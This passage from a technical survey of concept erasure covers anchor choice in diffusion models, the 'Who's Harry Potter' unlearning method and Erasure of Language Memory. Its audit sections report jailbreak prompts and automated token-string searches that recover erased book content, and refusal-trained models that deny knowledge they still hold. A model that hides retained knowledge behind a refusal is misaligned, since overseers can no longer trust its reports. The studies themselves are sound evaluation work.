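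Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, trace the resulting artefacts to the early denoising steps, which establish a plausible layout before later steps add detail. Pushing away from a concept at every step can disrupt that layout. Their method reverses the prompt's influence only in the later steps and needs no anchor. They also show that when another erasure method mapped "cat" to "forest", a poor anchor, simple prompts gave reasonable images but prompts describing a more complex scene gave incoherent ones.

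The anchor can be an empty prompt, which gives the same training target as η = 0 in Erased Stable Diffusion. The examples in *UnHype* (2026) suggest this is a poor choice. Mapping objects to an empty prompt produced unnatural textures, while mapping them to a broader category, such as "electronic device" for a cassette player, produced well-formed images. Erasing "chain saw" with an empty anchor also distorted hand saws and power drills, which kept their appearance with a suitable anchor.

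*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. One loss pushes the target's cross-attention vectors away from their original direction until the similarity falls below a limit. A second loss makes those vectors keep at least 40% of their original similarity to the anchor. On FLUX, both this method and Erased Stable Diffusion almost eliminated three target concepts, but Erased Stable Diffusion changed the model's other images more than six times as much, as measured by a standard statistical distance. The pull towards the anchor may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also includes losses that preserve other behaviour.

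### How the anchor affects collateral damage

Kumari and colleagues tried two other anchors for Grumpy Cat, the narrower "British Shorthair" and the broader "Felidae", and both worked. Later studies, which tested more concepts and less similar anchors, found that the choice of anchor matters considerably.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested seven kinds of replacement on 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. Erasure mostly damaged concepts close to the target, whatever the replacement. Synonyms caused the least damage but also erased the least. Among the other replacements, close relatives of the target preserved other concepts best. For example, replacing "English springer", a breed of dog, with "Clumber spaniel" worked better than replacing it with "dog". Unrelated concepts worked about as badly as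 an empty prompt when used as replacements.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) measured the trade-off on ten targets while changing only the type of anchor. In the table, suppression is the average relative fall in how strongly the images show the target, and damage is the same measure for the target's neighbours. The last column divides damage by suppression.

| Type of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Suppression of target | Damage to neighbours | Ratio |
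|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| Visually similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Broad or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| Distinct sibling | rabbit, wolf | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.18 |

Unrelated anchors erased the most and did the most damage. Siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, had the lowest ratio and beat broad or empty anchors on both measures. This counts somewhat against Kumari and colleagues' preference for a broader concept, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment groups broad anchors with empty ones and uses SPEED, a method that computes new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them.

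A broader anchor may include the target. A model asked for a "pet" will often draw a dog, so "pet" is a poor anchor for erasing "dog". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) therefore has a language model choose the immediate parent category, provided it does not imply the target, or a clearly different concept if no specific parent exists.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used SPEED to erase "cat" and counted how often a classifier still recognised a cat in images generated from cat prompts. The rate was 85% with an empty anchor, 92% with the fixed anchor "ground" and 0% with "dog". The "dog" version also protected a list of neighbouring animals, so the comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect, although protecting neighbours alone would probably not improve erasure.

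The anchor that best preserves a model may still be wrong for its users. Replacing Grumpy Cat with another cat gives users part of what they asked for, but replacing a cat with a dog does not. Chatthee and colleagues point out that an erased "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and they leave the choice to the user.

Reusing one anchor for many targets also damages other concepts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one after another. Concept ablation removed all of them, but recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 70.6% to zero. With Erased Stable Diffusion, recognition of those other celebrities fell to 12.9%, and the model still produced recognisable images of the erased celebrities 23% of the time.

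Wu and colleagues trace part of this damage to the shared anchor. They show that, in methods that compute new weights directly, each edit can change the model's response to the anchor, and that these changes accumulate in every prompt whose representation overlaps with the anchor's. Their own method holds the anchor's representation fixed and steers each new edit away from the directions of earlier ones. After 100 erasures, recognition was 65.9% for the other celebrities and 3.5% for the erased ones.

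## Who's Harry Potter: replacing a book's content with generic text

In an early experiment on text, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model forget the Harry Potter novels without retraining it from scratch. One of their two mechanisms subtracts a prediction that favours the books, much as Erased Stable Diffusion steers away from a named concept. The other replaces distinctive terms with generic ones, much as concept ablation replaces Grumpy Cat with "cat". Eldan and Russinovich did not derive either mechanism from the work on images.

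Reversing the training loss, so that the model is penalised whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, is an obvious alternative, but it has two problems. The first is that most words in a novel depend on ordinary English and not on the plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mainly damages its ability to continue the phrase "my name is". The second is that the penalty doesn't specify what the model should predict instead. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of one name raises that of the other.

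Eldan and Russinovich wanted to train the model on the word that a model never trained on the books would have predicted. They call this word the generic prediction. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

### Subtracting a model that knows the books better

Making a model know less is hard, but making it know more is easy. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a copy of Llama on the books for three more passes. This "reinforced" copy continues text in the direction of Harry Potter even when the prompt never mentions him. After "His best friends were", for example, it names Ron and Hermione. Comparing the two models shows which words the books make more likely. The generic prediction is

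v_generic = v_baseline − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where v_baseline and v_reinforced are the logits of the original and reinforced models. The difference in brackets is the amount by which the extra training raised each logit. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The coefficient α, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5, controls the strength of the penalty.

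Without the ReLU, this would be the target of Erased Stable Diffusion, with α in place of η. The original model's prediction corresponds to the unprompted prediction and the reinforced model's to the prompted one, so extra training replaces the prompt as the condition.

The ReLU limits the subtraction to tokens that the reinforced model favours more than the baseline model does, which are probably related to the books. Without it, the subtraction would also raise tokens that the reinforced model favours less, even though these are not necessarily good generic continuations. In the earlier three-word example, negative guidance raised "small" from 60% to 79%, largely because the prefix about Van Gogh had made it less likely. Adding the ReLU would give "starry" 3%, "red" 32% and "small" 65%, so "red" and "small" would keep their original ratio. TILDE does something similar for images by applying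 no penalty below a threshold.

A small drawback of the ReLU is that the arbitrary constant in the logits, which cancels out in plain subtraction, can change which tokens' logits count as having risen.

The subtraction fails when the likeliest candidates all come from the books. Suppose Harry leaves Dumbledore's office and goes to find a friend. The original model ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which knows the scene better, reverses them. With invented logits and α = 5, the formula gives:

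| Next token | Original model | Reinforced model | Generic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| "Hermione" | 9 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| "his" | 6 | 5 | 6 |

"Ron" is still the top prediction, and its probability has even risen because the main alternative is no longer likely. The method also has little effect where the context already makes a word from the books almost certain, since further training can hardly raise that word's probability.

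### Substituting terms throughout the text

For the second mechanism, Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic replacement for each. The combined dictionary had about 1,500 entries. For example, "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich call the original expressions "anchor terms", whereas in concept ablation the anchor is the replacement.

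The program translates each block of text with this dictionary and runs the original model on the result. After "Harry Potter studies", the model would predict "magic", but with a generic name in place of "Harry Potter", it might predict "art" or "the sciences". Those predictions become the labels for the untranslated text, so the student learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art". A replacement may have more or fewer tokens than the original term, so the program also records which positions in the two texts correspond.

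Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic or Hogwarts, so the student has to see the original names in its input while it learns continuations that lack the link. Giving the word "Harry" the internal vector of "Jon" would be simpler, but it would only rename the character, and anyone could make the same switch in a prompt and translate the answer back. Misspelled names undid Kumari and colleagues' edits to the table of token vectors, which supports this reasoning.

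The target has the same form as in concept ablation, because the student is given the original term and learns to match the original model's prediction for the substitute. However, concept ablation changes one noun in a short prompt, and the output is an image, so the noun never appears in it. In a novel, the substitutions occur throughout the text, and the model has to predict each word as well as use it as context for later words, so the replacements can end up in the labels.

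For example, the dictionary replaces both instances of "Harry" in "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" with "Jon". The label for the last word becomes "Jon", so the student learns that Harry introduces himself by another name. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's writing inconsistent. They fixed this by excluding each distinctive term from the loss after its first appearance in a block, and by lowering the logits of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

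The full method combines the two mechanisms by using the predictions on the translated text as the baseline in the formula. It then lowers the score of any token that the reinforced model scores higher than the baseline when given the untranslated text. Only the highest-scoring token becomes the label, so the student is trained on one token per position, whereas the image methods match the teacher's whole prediction. In one passage, the label for "Ron" was "her" and for "wands" was "gaze".

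### Results on the original tests

Eldan and Russinovich trained on 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They say this took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's original training, although they also report 30 minutes on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as an actor, writer and director, and said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero.

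"Who's Harry Potter" used a familiarity score as its main measure. GPT-4 checked the model's completions of 300 prompts based on the books for details that were not in the prompt. Details unique to the books counted five times as much as general themes such as wizardry. A second version of the score added up the probability of book-specific next tokens on 30 prompts.

| Measure | Original model | After 120 training steps |
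|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 66.3% | 65.7% |

Across all seven general benchmarks, the losses ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

Eldan and Russinovich also tested each mechanism alone. The reinforced model lowered familiarity only modestly and had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Substitution alone could match the combined method's familiarity score, so it accounted for most of the erasure. But it reduced general ability more than the combined method did, with HellaSwag falling to 54% and ARC-Challenge to 40%.

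The model still leaked a few details from the books. It named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it could supply the wizarding insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich considered these leaks no more detailed than Wikipedia. They expected non-fiction to be harder to erase because it has fewer distinctive names and often conveys ideas that a dictionary of terms can't replace. In addition, GPT-4 already contained information about the novels, which probably made the dictionary better than it would be for an obscure text.

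### Audits of the erased model

Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for knowledge of the books that remained in it. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that the familiarity score overstated how much the method had erased, because a high score requires the model to write the terms that training had suppressed. On their version of the score, the erased model scored 77% lower than the original, compared with about 98% lower in the 2023 results.

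Much of this erasure held under new conditions. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the erased model remained less familiar with the books than the original, although the original also did poorly in those languages. Jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round a model's restrictions, raised the erased model's familiarity score modestly, as did supplying a plot summary or the opening lines of the first book. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, had a larger effect and made the model almost as familiar with the books as the original Llama had been.

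The erasure looked much less effective on 1,239 trivia questions that Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write. On two-choice questions, the gap between the erased and original models shrank greatly, and on short-answer questions the erased model did slightly better than the original. The two-choice test requires only the letter A or B, so a model can pass it without writing any words from the books.

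Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the correct answer from each model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes were equally accurate for both models, and on hard ones they were only slightly less accurate for the erased model. Training had therefore changed the model's output far more than its internal representations. It also lowered the model's familiarity with four of the five neighbouring subjects tested, including English mythology.

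In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied the method to four models and searched automatically for token strings that would make them leak content from the books when added to a prompt. The search favoured strings that led the model to begin its response with a phrase such as "Let's meet a famous wizard!" and Harry Potter's name. Another language model then checked the response for references to the books that were not in the question. The share of prompts that produced a leak rose from zero to 8.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 22.7% to 67.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

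These figures show that the erased models can still mention the books, but they don't measure how much knowledge survived. To and Le did not run the same search on the original models, and the opening phrase includes Harry Potter's name. The original OPT-2.7B leaked nothing without the search, while its erased version leaked on 5.2% of prompts after the search.

### Averaging over many substitute names

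Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, asked why substitution works and used the answer to improve it. They worked with real people and treated the facts about a person as a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the text so far and the text to come. A biography that mentions someone's year of birth is likely to go on to the correct birthplace, because the same facts lie behind both. To remove that influence, they average over what the facts might have been:

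p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) p(E = e)

Here x is the text so far, Y is the next token and each e is one possible set of facts about the person. The notation do(X = x) means setting the text to x by intervention, so that the text carries no information about which facts are true. The original model has learned only the true facts, but giving it another person's name makes it predict as if that person's facts applied. The dictionary method is the special case with a single alternative e.

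The derivation led to three repairs. The first is to average the predictions for 20 substitute names. The second is to move the substitute name's probability to the real name in the output, which deals with the "my name is Jon" problem more directly than leaving tokens out of the loss. Without this step, a student trained with Donald Trump as the substitute for the actress Dany Robin answered a question about her birth name with Trump's. The third is to prompt the original model to complete a passage about the substitute person, which helps when other details in the text still point to the real person.

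Liu and colleagues tested the repairs on Llama-2-7B with the Wikipedia pages of 100 lesser-known people. Their version of the 2023 method used substitution only, without the reinforced model. GPT-4 scored the responses to questions about the erased people, with 1 as the best possible score for privacy and quality:

| Version | Privacy | Quality of response | Said the information was unavailable |
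|---|---|---|---|
| One substitute name | 0.75 | 0.67 | 49% |
| One name, with the second and third repairs | 0.93 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Twenty names, with all three repairs | 0.90 | 0.86 | 84% |

These models can say "I don't know" even though nobody trained them to. A target built from one substitute person may favour a particular false birthplace. Averaging over 20 people spreads the probability across many places, so admitting ignorance can become the most likely response. The student also generalised this behaviour from encyclopedia text to questions. An attack on its input vectors lowered a combined measure of forgetting only from 86% to 76%.

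However, averaging made the student less like a model that had never seen the data. Liu and colleagues checked this on TOFU, a benchmark in which developers teach a model facts about 200 invented authors and then have it forget some of them. A model trained without those authors is easy to build, and the version with one substitute name matched it better than the averaged version did, possibly because models often invent answers about people missing from their training data. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o judged such a model to have hallucinated on 74% of questions about the authors it had never seen. Making a model match one trained without the data is therefore a different goal from making it answer "I don't know", and a developer may have to choose between them.

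### False answers and "I don't know"

Some developers write the replacement text themselves, training the model on invented facts about the target. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training a model to refuse, using public figures as targets. After Llama-3-8B was trained on invented passages, its accuracy on unrelated knowledge fell 1.30 times as much as its accuracy on the target, compared with 0.44 times as much after training on refusals.

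Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to contradictions in the training data. If Stephen King is born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another, the two passages push the weights in different directions. Nearly half of the pairs of invented passages conflicted in this way, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. Writing every passage from one consistent false biography lowered accuracy on the target from 49% to 38% and left other knowledge almost unchanged. A mixture that was 90% consistent did not bring this improvement.

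Making the false passages consistent doesn't address Ye and colleagues' other finding, that models trained on falsehoods become less truthful in general. On a hallucination test unrelated to the targets, Llama's score fell from 71% to 38% after training on the original, inconsistent passages. Ye and colleagues list the Harry Potter method among those prone to contradictory substitutes, but they did not test it, and its labels are the model's own predictions for a fictional world. Their results therefore warn more strongly against inventing facts about real people than against this method.

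Refusals avoid false answers but tend to spread. Yuan and colleagues describe the standard method, which pairs each question about the target with one of 100 stock responses such as "I don't know". Questions about other people look much the same, so the model learns to refuse those too. Their repair adds a loss on the retained questions that favours the correct answer over the refusal:

−(1/β) log σ(−β log[p(refusal | question) / p(answer | question)])

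The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The more likely the refusal becomes relative to the answer, the more strongly this loss counteracts the change. Yuan and colleagues tested it by making Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people. The model's utility score for other, similar people fell from 0.61 to zero with ordinary training on the retained answers, but only to 0.53 with the new loss. Forgetting was equally strong in both cases.

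The wording of the replacement may matter little. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), the targets "I don't know.", "Hello." and an end-of-text marker gave nearly the same results on three datasets. The choice matters more in image models, where a poor anchor can damage many neighbouring concepts.

A more serious problem is that a refusal can hide an answer the model still has. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with Yuan and colleagues' method often refused open-ended questions about hazardous biology but still did well on the multiple-choice WMDP questions. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the same method scored 61 out of 100 for forgetting a tenth of TOFU's authors, and more than 80 when combined with a separate technique for removing the facts.

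Some developers therefore treat forgetting and refusing as separate tasks. Gu and colleagues start with a model in which another method has scrambled the internal representations of the target material, then train it to respond that it lacks the knowledge when asked about that material. To test it, they asked each question and followed every refusal with a second query. Their model refused both times nearly twice as often as the next best model.

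*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) separates forgetting from learning to refuse in a model that handles images and text, and checks where the forgotten answer ranks among four options. It ranked first in 16% of cases, second and third in 30% each, and last in 24%. Choosing the option the model considers least likely would therefore do no better than guessing. This check is useful for any method that works by subtraction, because pushing the right answer to the bottom of the list can reveal it.

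## Erasure of Language Memory: how the training target is built

Eldan and Russinovich needed a second model, trained further on the books, and a dictionary of about 1,500 terms to estimate what an uninformed model would predict. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) makes this estimate with only the original model. It runs that model on each document in the forget set twice, once after a prefix describing an expert on the subject and once after a prefix describing a novice. The difference between the two sets of predictions determines what the student model is trained to predict.

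Gandikota and colleagues released ELM in October 2024, revised the paper in July 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. Two of the four authors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also worked on Erased Stable Diffusion. The paper says that method inspired its attempt "to reduce the likelihood of a concept being generated". It traces the idea of using a language model as a classifier to Ho and Salimans's guidance for images, which Sanchez and colleagues had adapted to text. It also groups Erased Stable Diffusion with earlier language-model research in which developers prompted a model to behave more safely and then trained a model to behave that way without the prompt. The paper cites concept ablation as related work, and ELM's target also includes that method's idea.

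### A prefix as a class label

Let x be a document and c a prefix such as "The following text is about general biology". A language model can compute P(x|c), the probability of the document after that prefix. As with images, Bayes' rule then gives P(c|x) = P(x|c) · P(c) / P(x), the probability that the prefix came before a given document. P(c|x) therefore acts as a classifier, with prefixes as the class labels. Gandikota and colleagues call this "introspective classification". It compares probabilities that the model already computes, so there is no need to prompt the model to classify the text.

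The paper first reweights the model's distribution with a single prefix:

P*(x) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x)^η ∝ P(x) · [P(x|c) / P(x)]^η

Here a positive η makes text that suits the prefix more likely, and a negative η makes it less likely. With "You are an expert in bioweapons" as the prefix and a negative η, this is the formula that Erased Stable Diffusion uses.

ELM's own target uses two prefixes, c₋ for the concept to erase and c₊ for a safer alternative:

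P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(c₊|x) / P(c₋|x)]^η

In this version a positive η erases. Applying Bayes' rule to both classifiers gives

P(c₊|x) / P(c₋|x) = [P(x|c₊) / P(x|c₋)] · [P(c₊) / P(c₋)]

because P(x) appears in both and cancels. The last factor compares how common the two prefixes are in general. It would be hard to estimate, since few real documents begin "You are an expert in bioweapons", but it is the same for every document and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

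P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x|c₊) / P(x|c₋)]^η

This describes whole documents, while training works on one token at a time. Let h be the document so far and t a candidate for the next token. Adding t to the document changes the odds between the two labels as follows:

P(c₊|h, t) / P(c₋|h, t) = [P(c₊|h) / P(c₋|h)] · [P(t|h, c₊) / P(t|h, c₋)]

The first factor on the right depends only on the text so far, so it is the same for every candidate and also drops out. The target for the next token is therefore

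P_erased(t|h) ∝ P(t|h) · [P(t|h, c₊) / P(t|h, c₋)]^η

The original question was whether the model would classify the text as an expert's. For a single token, the question is how far that token shifts the odds between novice and expert. The target is computed from three of the original model's predictions, one with no prefix and one with each of the two prefixes. The student receives the same text with no prefix, and training reduces the cross-entropy between its prediction and the target. Separate losses preserve unrelated knowledge and fluency.

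### The target for one word

Suppose a passage from the Harry Potter novels has reached the words "Harry turned to" and only three tokens can follow. The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

| Next token | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Tom" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
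| "his" | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

For η = 1, multiplying the first column of probabilities by the ratios gives 0.533, 0.250 and 0.563. These add up to 1.346, and dividing each by that sum gives the target. For η = 2, the ratios are squared before the multiplication.

With the novice prefix, the model still gives "Ron" a probability of 60%, but the target lowers it to 40% at η = 1 and 10% at η = 2. ELM can therefore make a fact much less likely than the novice prefix alone does. This matters because a model prompted to respond as a novice often still gives high probability to facts a novice wouldn't know.

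The two harmless tokens also change relative to each other. Without a prefix, "his" is three times as likely as "Tom". At η = 2 it is only 1.7 times as likely, and above η = 3.8 "Tom" is more likely. Forgetting Harry Potter doesn't require this shift, which happens because "Tom" has the larger ratio and the formula boosts tokens with larger ratios more, without limit. ELM's formula has no neutral zone, unlike Eldan and Russinovich's method, where the ReLU creates one, and TILDE, where the threshold does.

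### What erasure strength means in text

Erased Stable Diffusion usually used η = 1 to erase nudity, and η = 10 seriously damaged unrelated objects. Gandikota and colleagues chose η = 500 for ELM after finding that lower values weakened the erasure and affected general benchmarks less.

The same value of η has different effects in the two methods because their targets have different units. An image model's target is a noise prediction, which grows in proportion to η. In the earlier example, where the original model predicted 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", η = 500 would give a target of 0.2 − 500 × 0.3 = −149.8, far outside the range of plausible noise. A language model's target is a set of probabilities that sum to one, so a very large η concentrates the probability on a single token instead of making the target grow.

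Taken literally, the formula already reaches that point at η = 500. In the worked example, "Tom" would be about 10⁶² times as likely as "his", and the original probabilities would hardly matter. A fourth token with an original probability of one in a billion and a ratio of 5.2, slightly above the 5 for "Tom", would become the most likely token. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. Most make no sense in any given place, and one of those may well have the largest ratio.

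Small accidental differences grow in the same way. If the ratios of two tokens differ by 1%, raising them to the power of 500 changes the tokens' relative odds by a factor of about 145. Under the literal reading, the target could therefore be nearly arbitrary wherever the two prefixes make little real difference, as in the middle of a stock phrase.

A large η could still plausibly help, because the expert and novice predictions probably converge as the document grows. The prefix is one sentence, but the document after it may run to 700 characters of expert writing, which becomes far more informative than the prefix for predicting the next token. If the novice assigned "Ron" a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.60, and the expert still assigned it 0.90, η = 2 would lower the target for "Ron" only from 80% to about 76%. A large η amplifies such small differences, but it also amplifies differences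 that arise by chance.

The equation does not show how the training program uses η = 500. The program could first rescale the ratios or ignore implausible tokens, which would make the setting much milder than it looks. The experimental evidence is mixed. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the separate fluency loss, Zephyr-7B wrote gibberish about the erased subject, as one would expect from a target made of improbable tokens. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, stayed fluent without that loss.

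*CRISP* (2025), which introduces a competing erasure method, also reports high values of η for ELM, from a search between 500 and 10,000. The selected values ranged from 800 for biology to 10,000 for cybersecurity, both in Llama-3.1-8B. This spread makes sense under the literal reading, because the target would already put nearly all its probability on one token at most positions, so raising η further would change little.

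### ELM beside the two image methods

B is the original model's prediction with no condition, E is its prediction under the condition to be erased, and N is its prediction under the replacement. We can compare the three targets using the example's numbers for "Ron", "Tom" and "his", with η = 1.

| Method | Target | "Ron" | "Tom" | "his" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | B · (B/E)^η | 64% | 11% | 25% |
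| Concept ablation | N | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| ELM | B · (N/E)^η | 40% | 19% | 42% |

If c₊ is an empty prefix, N equals B and ELM's target becomes that of Erased Stable Diffusion. Any other choice of c₊ adds an anchor, in the sense used for concept ablation. At η = 1 the combination is exact, because B · (N/E) can be rearranged as

N · (B/E)

The first factor is the target of concept ablation, and the second is the push away from the concept in Erased Stable Diffusion. For other values of η, the target is B · (N/B)^η · (B/E)^η, which pulls the original prediction towards the novice and pushes it away from the expert with equal strength. This is why "Ron" ends up lower than under either image method.

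The anchor partly addresses the complaint that negative targets specify what to avoid but not what to produce, though only when η is moderate. As η grows, the target moves away from the novice's prediction and becomes an extrapolation, as in Erased Stable Diffusion.

The methods differ more in the student's input. In Erased Stable Diffusion, the student receives the concept's name as its prompt and is trained to respond differently to that name. In ELM, only the original model receives the two prefixes. The student receives the document without them and has to recognise the subject from its content.

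This brings ELM's training closer to its derivation than in the 2023 method, where the formula describes images generated with no prompt but the student learns to match it under the prompt "Van Gogh". ELM's formula describes text with no prefix, and the student is trained on such text. The match is still incomplete because the formula covers every possible document, while the program applies it only to the forget set. On the retain set, another loss keeps the student close to the original model.

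Training on content should also make erasure depend less on wording. Xue and colleagues found that an object erased by name often reappears when the prompt uses a synonym. Erasure trained on thousands of passages about viruses is not tied to a single phrase that a user could avoid. The disadvantage is that only the documents define the concept. The student has to infer the boundary between hazardous and ordinary virology from the contrast between the forget and retain sets. *CRISP* reports that models erased with ELM often drifted off-topic even on harmless biology prompts, which suggests that the learned boundary was too wide.

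### What a novice prefix measures

The ratio N/E reflects every difference between the texts that the two prefixes call for, and whatever the texts have in common cancels. The choice of c₊ therefore determines what ELM treats as the concept. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues suggest either "novice in bioweapons" or "expert in biology" as the alternative to "expert in bioweapons". With "novice in bioweapons", both prefixes name the same subject and the ratio reflects the writer's level of expertise, so training should mainly remove detail about bioweapons. With "expert in biology", both prefixes describe an expert and the ratio reflects the difference between bioweapons and the rest of biology, so training should steer the text towards a neighbouring subject.

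A novice also writes differently from an expert. An expert may write "pathogen" where a novice writes "germ", and a novice is more likely to begin a sentence with "I think". These choices affect the ratio even when they carry no information about the facts. A student could lower its cross-entropy partly by becoming chatty and vague, and the loss would not distinguish this from knowing less.

One of the paper's sample responses suggests that the erased model picked up vocabulary from the prefix. Given a question about an Epstein–Barr virus protein and its role in cancer, the model rambled about computer viruses and video games, and asked whether "the novice writer" really did not know of a connection to the virus. The rambling could also have come from the fluency training, which uses a stock sentence that proposes changing to a more "fun and interesting" topic.

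Gandikota and colleagues tested in another experiment whether the target carries any useful information. They replaced it in the erasure loss with a random vector, kept the rest of the training the same, and measured accuracy on the WMDP questions, where random guessing would get 25% right.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 44.3% |
| Random target | 57.9% | 28.7% |
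| ELM's target | 29.7% | 27.2% |

For biology, a random target removed little of the model's ability, so the contrast between expert and novice clearly matters. For cybersecurity, a random target did almost as well as the real one, but it also made the model incoherent, so the low score there may reflect general disruption more than forgetting. The experiment cannot show whether the useful part of the target is knowledge or style. Comparing prefix pairs that differ only in tone with pairs that differ only in expertise would help separate the two.

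### A simulated novice and an untaught model

Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the concept had never appeared in its training data. No such model is available to provide the training target, so the method uses the original model with a novice prefix instead. This assumes that a model can imitate ignorance of a concept it has learned.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Much of the text on the web is by people who know little about their subject, and a language model learns to continue their text as well as text by experts. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models with only this initial training reproduce many of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of real people, though less often than people do. These models also struggle to "unknow" what a described person should not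 know, as do models trained further to follow instructions.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in simulated surveys. They asked models from two companies to play a consumer and rate obscure but real products and organisations from 1 to 7. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When the prompt stated that the consumer had never heard of a real item, the models never claimed to know it in 192 direct questions. They still rated items with a good documented record 0.32 points higher than their twins on average, and the difference was positive for all five models tested.

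The leak could also lower scores. For household chemicals, where the question concerned a documented hazard, real items with a bad record scored 0.57 points below their invented twins. Some of these differences may come from the names themselves, since an invented name cannot match a real one in every respect. Even so, a model's statement that it does not know something is poor evidence that the knowledge does not affect its output.

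The same experiment suggests that pretending removes much of the influence. In a version without the explicit statement of ignorance, simulated experts rated the favourable items 5.51 on average, while simulated consumers with little knowledge rated them 3.89 and the invented twins 3.37. Playing the consumer therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between an expert's rating and a rating made without knowledge of the item.

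In ELM, the original model faces a further difficulty in playing the novice, because the knowledge is also in its context. It receives the novice prefix followed by an expert's text, and has to predict the next word as if it hadn't understood that text. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied a similar situation. In one scene, two mechanics discuss in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character about the conversation. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, which gave a baseline for lucky guesses.

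Across 11 open-weight models, the share of replies in which characters used information they could not have understood was 67 percentage points higher than the baseline. For information they could not have heard, it was 72 points higher. Most of the models correctly stated the character's limits when asked. Larger models were often worse. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate for speech in an unknown language rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion. Five of six proprietary models rarely used information the character could not have, so the task is possible. However, ELM needs access to a model's weights, and its published tests used open models.

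Two further results suggest that a simulated novice is fragile. For one model, Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene description raised the leakage of unheard speech from zero to 62 points, so the exact wording of ELM's prefixes may matter more than the derivation implies. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing students with an assigned misconception could reason consistently with it at first, but abandoned it and went back to solving the problem once they received feedback. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) points to a likely cause: developers train models to perform well, and a low-performing role conflicts with that training.

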